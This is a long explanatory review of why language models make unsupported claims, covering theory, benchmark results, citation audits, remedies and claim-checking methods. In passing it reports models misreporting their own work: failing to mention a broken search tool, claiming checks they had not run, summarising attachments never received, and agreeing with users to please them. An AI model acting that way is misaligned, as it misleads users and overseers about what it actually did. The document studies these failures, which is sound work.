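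Miao and Kearns then made four older language models miscalibrated on purpose, by repeating a small share of the examples while fine-tuning them on invented biographies. If the theory is right, a model that is overconfident about facts it has learned should less often state things it hasn't learned. In T5-small, false statements fell by roughly 40%. The two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, improved by only 8 to 10%, and only when the repetition came early in training. Late repetition made them worse. These results support the direction of the effect in small models with artificial facts, but its size varies too much to predict how large it would be in a commercial system.

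Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to another assumption of the 2023 version, that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. If it were, a model could almost never discover anything. In science, what is already known makes some untested statements much more plausible than others. The paper calls these more plausible statements the frontier. It shows that a model generating statements from the frontier will produce truths and falsehoods in a ratio of γ to 1 − γ, where γ is the average chance that a statement it generates is true. At γ = 0.5 the model makes one false statement per discovery, and at γ = 0.1 it makes nine.

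They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. The correct answers came from data newer than the models' knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more one-off facts consistently led to more correct proposals, so one-off facts are not simply a defect in the data. This is also a reason not to try to train all guessing out of a model. A chemist can use a list of candidates even if only one in ten is right, provided they are labeled as candidates.

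Missing facts don't explain every unsupported claim either. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) asked ten small pretrained models 200 questions about recurring events, 150 times each. For many questions, the same model gave both right and wrong answers. They conclude that the model had the knowledge and failed to retrieve it. That may be too strong, since a model that had half-learned a fact and gave the right answer a 40% probability would produce the same mixture. They also analysed only questions that a model sometimes got right, so their data can't show how common this is. But the mixed answers do show that a wrong answer is poor evidence that the right one was absent from the weights.

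### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues think unsupported answers are avoidable. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never make an error. It would be badly calibrated in their sense, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in real text, but a finished product doesn't have to imitate real text. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, said in a talk that later training could in principle reduce these errors to zero. They attribute its failure to do so to the way models' answers are marked.

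Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected score is *p* for answering and 0 for declining. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than declining whenever the guess could be right. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

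Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *k* points. The expected score for answering becomes

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is above 0 only when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence level *t*, set *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*), because then *k*/(1 + *k*) = *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 here, which doesn't agree with its own formula.) A model that is 80% sure can then expect 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points for answering and should answer. At 70% it can expect −0.2 and should decline, and at exactly 75% the choice makes no difference.

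Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state *t* in the instructions for each question, so that a model can be marked on whether it declines at the right point. They also want this change made to the main benchmarks, because developers compete on those and a few extra tests of honesty would have little influence by comparison. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed mark answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Its suggested scores are 5 or 6 for a fair response with some invented content and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user. "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4.

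The calculation is correct, but it shows only the best strategy for a test-taker trying to maximise its score. It explains how models behave only if developers train and select them in ways that push them towards that strategy. This is plausible, but the paper has no experiment in which the same model is trained under both marking schemes. OpenAI concedes in its own summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". It also compares two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The one that almost never declined to answer was slightly more accurate, at 24% against 22%, but gave wrong answers 75% of the time against 26%. Right-or-wrong marking can therefore reward the worse model. But a developer can release a model that declines half the time and lose very little accuracy, so benchmarks do not force developers to release models that guess.

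### A pathway for declining to answer

The argument about marking treats the model as a black box. In a 2025 study of Claude, Anthropic looked for the internal mechanism that determines whether the model answers a question. The study examined features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, but features for a "known entity" override this default, sometimes wrongly.

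For example, Claude says that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they activated the "known answer" features or suppressed the "can't answer" ones, Claude responded fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess. This is causal evidence because the researchers changed only the internal activity, and the answer changed as a result.

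Ordinary errors may arise when a name is familiar to the model but the fact in question is not. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. On Anthropic's reading, the name was familiar enough to switch off Claude's default of declining to answer, and the model then had to produce some title. This would also explain why invented details so often attach to real people and journals. But this explanation rests on a few worked examples in one model, and nobody knows what share of Claude's errors arise this way.

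Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Claude because Anthropic does not publish its weights, but Ferrando and colleagues found something similar in Google's open Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025). Internal signals indicated whether the model recognised the name of an athlete, film, city or song. By strengthening these signals, the researchers could make the model decline questions about famous names or invent facts about unknown ones. Signals they had identified in the pretrained model also controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that later training teaches the model to decline using an existing recognition signal.

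Paul Jorion, in a blog post on Anthropic's study, thinks fluent guessing can be explained without a suppressed default, because language models never say "I don't know" unless someone teaches them to. He is probably right about where the default comes from. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognise names, found that many models usually decline when a name is little known, while others never decline and always produce a confident biography. Declining is therefore something that some models have learned, not a feature of language models in general. But his argument doesn't explain why a model that has learned to decline sometimes fails to, and the interventions on Claude and Gemma are evidence about that.

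Work from 2026 suggests that a familiar name is only one of several things that can lead a model to an unsupported answer. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compared internal activity in two Gemma 2 models on different sets of questions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, misleading associations were strong and the activity that normally keeps them in check was weak; the problem was not a failure to recall the fact. *PRISM* (2026) describes cases where the right answer was in the prompt, but the model attended to general names instead of the words that determined the answer, and answered from a stored association. The misreading of Nagel on physicalism could arise this way, since the extract contained the sentence that refutes it. *HalluSAE* (2026) linked individual features to specific errors, such as swapped numbers and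 names, though the four clean examples it presents were chosen from the fifty highest-ranked features.

*PRISM* also reports a result that seems to count against the idea that models decline by default. In four small open models, refusing took more computation than answering, and the paper suggests that inventing an answer can take less computation than refusing. However, the increase was about 6% in every model, even though the largest has roughly eight times as many parameters as the smallest. Such a consistent increase looks more like the effect of slightly longer text than of anything specific to refusal.

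### Pressures that come with prose

Most of these experiments use short questions with a single correct answer. An essay or a literature review makes different demands.

Genre is one cause of unsupported claims. After the words "A standard objection to this view is", the most probable continuation is an objection, whether or not anyone has ever raised it. In a scholarly paragraph, a name and a year are likely to follow a claim about what researchers have found. In both cases, the form of the text calls for a specific item that the model's weights may not hold. A human author who can't think of a standard objection can delete the phrase, but a model generating text in order can't remove it unless it drafts and revises. This is an inference from how models write, not an experimental result.

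Long answers also complicate the statistics because they can be partly wrong. Kalai and colleagues count a biography as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though they acknowledge that it would be more natural to count degrees of error. They note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". In prose, a model can nearly always use vaguer wording, so it could often avoid an unsupported claim without declining the task.

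Requests can presuppose that an answer exists. "Name one paper by" someone assumes that there is one and that the model can name it, and "What is the standard objection?" assumes that there is a standard objection. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) cites a case where GPT-3, given incomplete clinical prompts, produced fluent but invented prescriptions. *Squish and Release* (2026) examined models that go along with a false premise under pressure in a conversation. It found that an internal signal that had responded correctly earlier in the conversation became suppressed, and that the suppression could be reversed. If that holds more widely, models have the means to reject some of the unsupported claims they make.

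Removing the presupposition from a question doesn't always stop a model from making up an answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) traces some of the problem to the people who rate answers during training, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Preference training then teaches the model to give such answers. The paper takes this point from earlier work and does not test it. GPT-4's poorer calibration after reinforcement learning fits this account, but other changes in training could also have caused it. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues is better evidence that rewarding satisfaction can produce baseless claims, though its reward was designed to do so. Preference training can also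 reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which it reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which raters can recognise as wrong.

Raters may also reward agreement. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* warns that feedback training makes models tend to agree with users, and that this is most dangerous when a researcher asks for criticism of an interpretation. A scholar who asks a model whether the literature supports a thesis may therefore get a confident yes, with support supplied to fit that answer.

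### Objections to the OpenAI account

Russ Abbott, in a blog post on OpenAI's summary, accepts its explanation of pretraining but thinks that this explanation undermines the proposed remedy. The training text has no labels for true and false, so models learn only to produce fluent language. He compares them to a 3D printer that makes detailed objects, and argues that we should no more expect a model to judge whether its sentences are true than expect the printer to judge whether an object suits its purpose.

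Language models can have information about whether their answers are likely to be right, unlike a printer, which has no information about what its objects are for. Pretrained GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the experiments on name recognition found usable signals of what a model knows. The printer comparison, like the argument that models cannot have beliefs, infers too much about what training produces from the training objective. A better marking scheme could make use of the information models already have.

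A more practical worry is that the scheme relies on the model's own estimate of its confidence. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) argues that instructions to refuse will be unreliable when the model's self-assessment is part of the failure, and recommends a check outside the model. This could happen in the Karpathy example, where a familiar name may make the model overconfident about everything connected with it. Kalai and colleagues admit that existing models may not decline at the right thresholds. They reply that one can measure this by comparing a model's accuracy and errors at different values of *t*, and that developers will improve what the main tests measure.

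Whether errors are avoidable also depends on how much a model is expected to do. The database with a calculator makes no errors because it answers almost nothing. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. They can still say that a model can decline any particular question, but one that declined whenever it was uncertain would be of little use for suggesting hypotheses or drafting an argument.

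Even a perfect version of the marking scheme would allow unsupported claims, because it rewards well-judged confidence without requiring evidence. At *t* = 0.75, a model that is 90% sure of a publication date should answer, and if the date is right, it gets the point without naming a source. This is good enough for many everyday questions, but it works less well for claims about what most philosophers think, because there is usually no answer key to mark them against.

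## How often do current models do it, and what brings the rate down?

Kalai and colleagues wanted tests to take marks off for wrong answers. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis does this in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that it runs on new models. The questions cover business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities, and models answer them without web search. The past year's results show that the best models now get far more questions right, but whether they also guess less when they don't know the answer varies greatly between developers.

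### Questions answered from memory

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, with no penalty for declining. The "hallucination rate" is

wrong / (wrong + partly answered + declined).

The denominator includes only questions the model failed to get right, so the rate measures how often it gave a wrong answer to those questions. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of the model's answers that are wrong, which is usually much lower.

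Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy, with 79%, and on net score, with 67. The gap between the two figures means that it gives a wrong answer to about 12% of the questions. It fails to get 21% of the questions right, so its hallucination rate should be about 12/21, or 57%. (Rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have a rate of only 4%. Their net scores are at most 64, the third-best score on the leaderboard, so they get at most about 65% of the questions right. The table uses this upper limit for Gemini 4.

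| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4, at most 65% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 65 |
| Wrong | 12 | 1.4 |
| Declined or partly answered | 9 | 33.6 |
| Net score | 67 | 64 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Share of full answers that are wrong | 13% | 2% |

The last row matters most to someone who has just received an answer. About one in eight of Fable 5.2's answers to these hard questions is wrong, compared with about one in fifty of Gemini 4's. Even if Gemini 4's accuracy were only 50%, its figure would be one in twenty-six.

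Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of three points raises that threshold to 75%. With that penalty, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 36 = 43, while Gemini 4 would score 44 even at an accuracy of 50%. This comparison isn't quite fair, since a model told about the higher penalty might decline to answer more often. But for a scholar checking dates, one wrong date can do more harm than several blanks, so the higher penalty seems more appropriate.

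The Fable scores warrant caution because they include answers from another Claude model, which handles requests flagged by the safety filters in Anthropic's product. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9% of the questions for the earlier Claude Fable 5. Leaked questions are less of a worry, because average scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the questions Artificial Analysis publishes and those it keeps private.

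### A year of results

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, all but three of the models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score just above zero, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). That version had 6,000 questions. In October 2026 the company removed those that had become too easy, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 in the current version. Most models score lower on the new set, so the rise from just above 0 to 67 understates the improvement.

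Hallucination rates have not followed the same course. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, which the announcement gives as both 26% and 28%. Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of 48%, and the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times Haiku's. Google's models have therefore gone from around 80% or more to 4%, while Anthropic's best model, at about 57%, has a higher rate than Claude 4.1 Opus had a year earlier. Fable 5.2 makes fewer errors mainly because it has much more factual knowledge.

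Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 show that a model can become more accurate without becoming more reliable. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives each model's accuracy and hallucination rate on the older version of the test, and we can calculate the rest from these.

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Wrong (calculated) | 22.0% | 23.8% |
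| Net score (calculated) | 43.4 | 43.4 |

Fable 5.1's right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, as if it had attempted another 3.6 questions in every hundred and got half of them right, the rate expected from guessing between two possible answers. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the safety and performance report that comes with a new model, also says that Fable 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a similar change in Opus 5, which answers more often when it is uncertain and whose hallucination rate rose by 14 points.

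OpenAI's hallucination rate, by contrast, fell in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92%, meaning it almost never declined a question it couldn't answer. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 51%, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that its accuracy also rose by 4 points. A model can therefore guess much less without answering fewer questions correctly, at least if it also knows more.

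### What developers test for themselves

AA-Omniscience uses short questions with settled answers, while people ask chatbots about all sorts of things. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reran ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors overall than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

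These questions are realistic, but OpenAI chose them in a way that favours a new model. Every conversation is in the set because some earlier model failed at it. A new model that was no better overall but made different mistakes would repeat few of the flagged errors. The set also leaves out errors that users never noticed, and an unsupported claim that sounds right is especially easy to miss. OpenAI warns that error rates in this test are much higher than in ordinary use because the cases are unusually hard.

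Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections for factual hallucinations, questions with false premises, honesty under pressure and "input hallucinations". *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of those sections, reports that the model did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure. Separate sections are useful because a model can be good at declining obscure questions and still go along with a user's false premise.

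An input hallucination is a claim about material the model never received. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an attached report, but the upload failed. The honest response is to say that there is no attachment, but a model can instead guess the report's contents from its file name and summarise those. Everything in the summary is unsupported, and a user who doesn't know the upload failed has no reason to suspect it.

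In one simple test, OpenAI gives a model a task that would normally need a web search, but with a search tool that doesn't work, and counts how often the model's final message fails to mention the problem. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a related test on coding tasks, Sol made false statements about its own work, such as reporting checks it had not run, four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage it, so users should see such failures less often. The improvement still matters for research, because a literature review that a model wrote from memory can look just like one based on a search, and the reader depends on the model to disclose the difference.

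### Working from a supplied text

When the model does receive the document, testers can compare its output with it. One measure is the share of claims in a summary that the document supports, but a model can get a perfect score by writing almost nothing. A model that refuses every request makes no unsupported claims, and neither does one that copies the first sentence of each document.

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate has the same weakness. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. It probably declines to answer nearly every question, since a model that small is very unlikely to have the best judgment about what it knows. A low rate therefore means little unless the reader also knows the model's accuracy.

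Some newer tests avoid this by also requiring useful work. Harvey LAB-AA gives models 120 legal tasks. A panel of three judges checks each piece of work against a list of criteria and the task's source documents. Work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. A refusal also gets no credit, because it meets no criteria.

Other tests can miss unsupported claims. In MLCR-AA, models answer questions about long medical records, and judges pass an answer if it is complete and doesn't contradict the record. An invented detail that the record neither confirms nor contradicts could therefore pass. In the terms Maynez and colleagues use, the test catches intrinsic hallucinations but can miss extrinsic ones.

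AA-Briefcase, one of the four tests that carry the most weight in the company's overall index, has a similar gap. Models work through business projects with thousands of source files and hand in reports. Other models grade the reports against a list of criteria, without seeing the files that the reports cite. Their instructions are to "judge citations on whether they are present, specific, and well-formed". Models produce well-formed citations easily, and a report could get credit for one even if the cited page doesn't support the claim. Criteria about the content will catch some of these cases, because a wrong figure fails even with a perfect citation.

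Long documents remain difficult for the best models. GDP.pdf tests models on 100 professional tasks based on 4,592 pages of documents. GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of its attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 27%. The failure rates set only a loose upper limit on how often the models make unsupported claims, since an answer can also fail by leaving something out or miscalculating.

### References on request

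An audit of ten models checked 69,557 citations that the models produced on request. The best model fabricated 11.4% of its citations, and the worst fabricated 56.8%. Even at the lower rate, a list of twenty references would contain about two works that don't exist.

The range is so wide that a single average for "language models" would not be very informative. The audit also counted only fabricated references, not real papers cited for claims they don't support, so the share of references that fail to support their claims could be higher.

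Models also invent web addresses, even though a model with search can copy them from its results. In one study, between 3% and 13% of the addresses that models supplied were invented. Deep-research agents, which search many pages and then write a long report, had the highest rates. So access to search does not guarantee that a link came from the search, though someone reading a long report full of links might reasonably assume it did.

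These figures describe what models produce when someone asks for references. They don't measure how many invented references reach print, because authors and editors remove some of them.

### Search, quotation and a second check

The most direct remedy for a missing fact is to look it up. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), Yona, Geva and Matias, researchers at Google and Tel Aviv University, argue that a model that can search doesn't have to store every fact, but must still decide when to search and how far to trust the results. They cite studies in which search agents used their tools far more than they needed to, which wastes time and money. Failing to search is worse for the reader, because a model that is wrongly confident will answer without checking.

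A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programmer who asks about "MCP" (Model Context Protocol). A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and retrieve irrelevant pages. A search can also bring in false claims, as it probably did with bixonimania. Yona and colleagues want a model to weigh a retrieved page against what it already has reason to believe, but this only helps if the model's stored knowledge is more reliable than the page.

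Developers can also have the model quote a passage before making a claim about it. In the example about Nagel, a model that first copied out his sentence about physicalism would have had the words "it would be a mistake to conclude" in front of it when it wrote the summary. A reader could also find the passage in seconds. Quoting makes the answer longer, and it works badly for claims that no single passage supports, such as a claim about what most philosophers think when nobody has surveyed them. The model can also quote accurately and then draw the wrong conclusion.

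A second pass, in which the same model or another one checks the draft, can remove right answers along with wrong ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a checker removes 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Applied to Fable 5.2's results, it would cut wrong answers from 12 to about 2 per hundred questions and right answers from 79 to 71. That trade-off would be worthwhile for most scholarly work. But if the checker has no sources and draws on the same stored knowledge as the model that wrote the draft, it will tend to accept the same errors, and the gain will be smaller.

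Giving a model more time to reason is another option. Yona and colleagues cite several studies of earlier models in which longer reasoning increased hallucinations and made models decline to answer less often. Fable 5.2 doesn't show this. Between its "high" and "max" settings, accuracy rises from 77% to 79% and the net score from 64 to 67, so wrong answers stay at about 12% or 13%. The extra reasoning helps a little, but reasoning more can take many more tokens. On the company's wider set of tests, Fable 5.1 used eleven times as many at its highest setting as at its lowest.

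### Changing the marks

Artificial Analysis has partly adopted Kalai and colleagues' main recommendation. It includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, one of the rankings that developers compete on, so wrong guesses now lower a model's overall score. If developers improve what the main tests measure, hallucination rates should fall.

The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, which fits the prediction. But GPT-5.6 Sol, also released after the benchmark, had one of the highest rates on record. The existence of a penalty was evidently not enough to change that model, and much else changed between it and Astra.

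The index also, oddly, gives credit to a model that declines every question. Accuracy makes up 10% of the total score, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Such a model would get none of the 10% but all of the 5%, which is a third of the credit available for the two measures.

A strong model's total score can fall when the model improves. Using the rounded figures, Fable 5.2 earns 7.90 points for accuracy and 2.14 for its hallucination rate, a total of 10.04 out of 15. Suppose it learned one more fact and correctly answered a question that it now declines, with its other answers unchanged. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, worth 8.00 points. But its 12 wrong answers would be out of 20 failures instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise to 60% and earn only 2.00 points. The total would fall to 10.00.

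The net score doesn't have this problem, because it adds a point for every right answer and subtracts one for every wrong answer. Developers are unlikely to train models to withhold right answers to gain 0.04 points. Still, the example shows that a scoring rule meant to discourage guessing needs to be designed as carefully as the rules it replaces.

### The price of declining

Giving models more credit for declining to answer reduces unsupported claims only if they can tell which answers to hold back. Yona and colleagues doubt that models can do this well enough. Their argument covers only factual questions that have clear answers and that models answer without tools. They argue that most progress on these questions has come from models storing more facts, and much less from models getting better at recognising what they don't know.

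Their argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. A model discriminates if it gives higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to withhold because it is the same for all of them.

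AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. In the published studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies.

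They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To bring its error rate down to 5%, the model has to discard 52% of its right answers, which leaves 36 of the original 75 in every hundred answers. They call this loss the "utility tax".

| AUROC | Right answers lost in cutting errors from 25% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
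| 0.95 or more | under 5% |

This explains why a developer might prefer a model that guesses. A product that refuses half the questions it could have answered correctly will annoy its users, and they may not notice the errors it avoids.

Yona and colleagues offer further evidence that the problem is more than a habit of guessing. Internal signals of truth, like those described in *The Geometry of Truth*, often don't generalize to new kinds of question, and models make some errors with high internal confidence. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained models to confess to deliberately breaking rules, but the training did not carry over to hallucinations, since a model can't confess to an error it has no internal signal of.

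This is a conjecture about what models can do, and most of the measurements behind it come from older models. The newest results cast some doubt on it. Gemini 4's rate of 4% shows that a leading model can decline nearly everything it would get wrong. But the rate doesn't measure how many right answers Gemini 4 withholds to achieve this, and the model's accuracy is at least 14 points below Fable 5.2's. Part of that gap could come from withholding right answers, and part from knowing less. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra could now be withholding some right answers, with new knowledge making up for them.

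Yona and colleagues recommend that developers publish the whole curve showing how many right answers a model keeps at each error rate. A method that only makes a model more cautious moves it along the same curve, while one that makes it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones raises the curve. They also want developers to check whether training a model to decline obscure questions makes it evasive about easy ones, or less helpful with code and creative work.

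### Saying how sure the model is

Yona and colleagues propose that models express doubt instead of choosing between a confident answer and none. They redefine a hallucination as a confident error, meaning incorrect information given without appropriate qualification. A suitably hedged false statement counts instead as "a hypothesis offered for consideration".

Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it withholds them all, the user loses 60 right answers. If it states them all as fact, the user gets 40 false answers with no warning. If it adds a phrase like "I think, but I'm not certain" to each, the user keeps the 60 right answers and knows that any of the 100 could be wrong, but has to check each one before relying on it.

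A model that adds "I may be wrong" to everything doesn't help the reader tell which claims to doubt. Yona and colleagues therefore ask for "faithful uncertainty", in which the doubt a model expresses matches its internal uncertainty. They define internal uncertainty by how likely the model would be to give a conflicting answer if asked again.

For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, each without a hedge, even though its internal uncertainty was high. A model with faithful uncertainty would have presented each date as a guess. It could have done this without having the right date or detecting that its answer was wrong, because its own probabilities contained all the information it needed. This is the main reason Yona and colleagues think faithful uncertainty is achievable, while perfect discrimination may not be.

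They call the broader ability metacognition, which means being aware of one's own uncertainty and able to act on it. In a conversation, a model acts on it by telling the user. An agent with tools acts on it by searching when its confidence is low and reporting doubt when a source conflicts with what the model has stored.

Current models are a long way from matching their hedging to what they know, and training them to do so is difficult. People rarely express doubt in the authoritative text that models learn from, so developers have to teach hedging with examples. But whether "I'm not sure" is correct depends on what the particular model knows, which changes during training. A fixed set of examples will therefore teach some models to doubt facts they know and to sound sure of facts they don't. Later training also tends to make models more overconfident. And a model might learn a shortcut,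 such as hedging whenever a name looks rare, instead of using its internal uncertainty.

Yona and colleagues also respond to the objection that users prefer decisive answers. They suggest expressing doubt only about the particular date or line of code that is uncertain, so the rest of the answer can stay direct. That seems right for scholarly prose too, because readers can't tell from a general disclaimer at the end of an essay which claims to check.

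Under the redefinition, a developer could report fewer hallucinations after adding hedges, even if the model made as many false statements as before. Comparisons over time would then need to report both confident errors and all errors.

A more serious limit is that a model can be consistently wrong. A model that had learned about bixonimania from its training text might describe the disease the same way every time. Its confidence would faithfully reflect that consistency, but the description would still be wrong. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge will remove them. These mistakes still count as hallucinations under the new definition, because the model states them with confidence.

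The definition also leaves out confident claims that are true by luck, which are unsupported but not errors. But for false claims, it fits the idea of an unsupported claim fairly well, because both concern what the writer presents as fact.

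## How can a reader or a program find unsupported claims in a text?

Readers can't tell from the prose which of a model's claims lack support, so the standard method is to check the claims one at a time. (Working out whether a machine wrote the text is a separate task, and wouldn't settle the matter, because people make unsupported claims too.) A person and a program can follow the same steps:

1. Split the text into single claims.
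2. Decide which claims need support.
3. Retrieve evidence for each of them.
4. Run an entailment check, which tests whether the evidence, if true, would make the claim true.
5. Report "supported", "contradicted" or "no evidence found".

Two programs, FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024), made this the usual approach. As Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, FActScore breaks a text into statements that each contain one piece of information, but its splitting method suits only biographies. SAFE works on other subjects too. It rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense alone, drops claims irrelevant to the question, and searches the web for evidence on the rest.

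The four sentences about Nagel's paper contain six claims, because the publication sentence has two and the physicalism sentence also includes a definition. The definition only gives a word's meaning in the summary, so a checker can reasonably skip it.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel holds that an organism has conscious mental states only if there is something it is like to be that organism | Page 436 | Supported |
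| Nagel concludes that physicalism is false | Page 446 | Contradicted |
| The paper appeared in *The Philosophical Review* | Cover sheet of the archived copy | Supported |
| The paper appeared in 1974 | Cover sheet of the archived copy | Supported |
| Most philosophers now regard the bat example as the paper's weakest point | None in the paper; needs a survey or literature review | No evidence found |

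The entailment check runs in one direction, from the source to the summary. Nagel writes "if and only if", which entails the summary's weaker "only if". If the two phrases were swapped, the summary would fail the check.

### Splitting the text

A program can change a claim's meaning when it extracts it from a sentence. If it shortens "He concludes that physicalism is false" to "Physicalism is false", the next step will be to look for evidence about the mind instead of evidence about what Nagel concluded. If it drops "most" from "Most philosophers regard the bat example as the paper's weakest point", a single critical article might be enough to make the claim seem supported.

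*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One earlier system reduces this to "France has population of 64.5 million" and puts the date and the exclusion in separate claims. A source that counts the overseas departments would then appear to contradict a correct statement. Another system keeps the sentence whole, so a wrong year makes the entire claim fail even if the population figure is right. TriQua attaches the date and the exclusion to the main claim as labelled qualifiers, and the checker marks which part is wrong.

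Models rarely make outright mistakes when they split a text into claims, at least on simple material. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original, but 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

Splitting can still make the final verdict worse. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested several methods on short, complex claims that came with their evidence. With one large model as the checker, judging each claim whole scored 87.6 and splitting it with TriQua scored 83.5 on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. With another model, the gap was only 0.3 points. Splitting made the checker too strict, because one rejected part was enough to reject the whole claim.

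Longer passages are better checked in parts. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a checker that their company sells. On multi-sentence summaries of news articles, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, judging each summary whole, caught 21. Many of the additional catches came from checking each sentence separately, which isolated a single wrong detail in an otherwise accurate summary. For an essay, a sensible compromise is to check each sentence and split it further only when it makes separate assertions.

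### Choosing what to check

Some sentences need no evidence. According to *DecMetrics* (2025), treating examples and hypotheticals as checkable would penalise a text unfairly. Sentences that mix fact with judgment are harder to handle. Whether the bat example is weak is a judgment that perhaps no source can settle, but whether most philosophers think so is a question of fact.

People often disagree about which claims are factual errors and which are matters of judgment. For *PremiseCheck* (2026), two authors each labeled 178 peer-review comments that experts had judged incorrect as factual errors, matters of judgment or unclear cases. They disagreed on 38 comments (21%), and for 17 of those, one chose factual error and the other chose judgment.

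A claim can also be well supported but irrelevant. Amatya and colleagues found that, for models that wrote long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 15 percentage points. A model trained on such a score could therefore improve it by adding irrelevant facts that are easy to support.

### Finding the evidence

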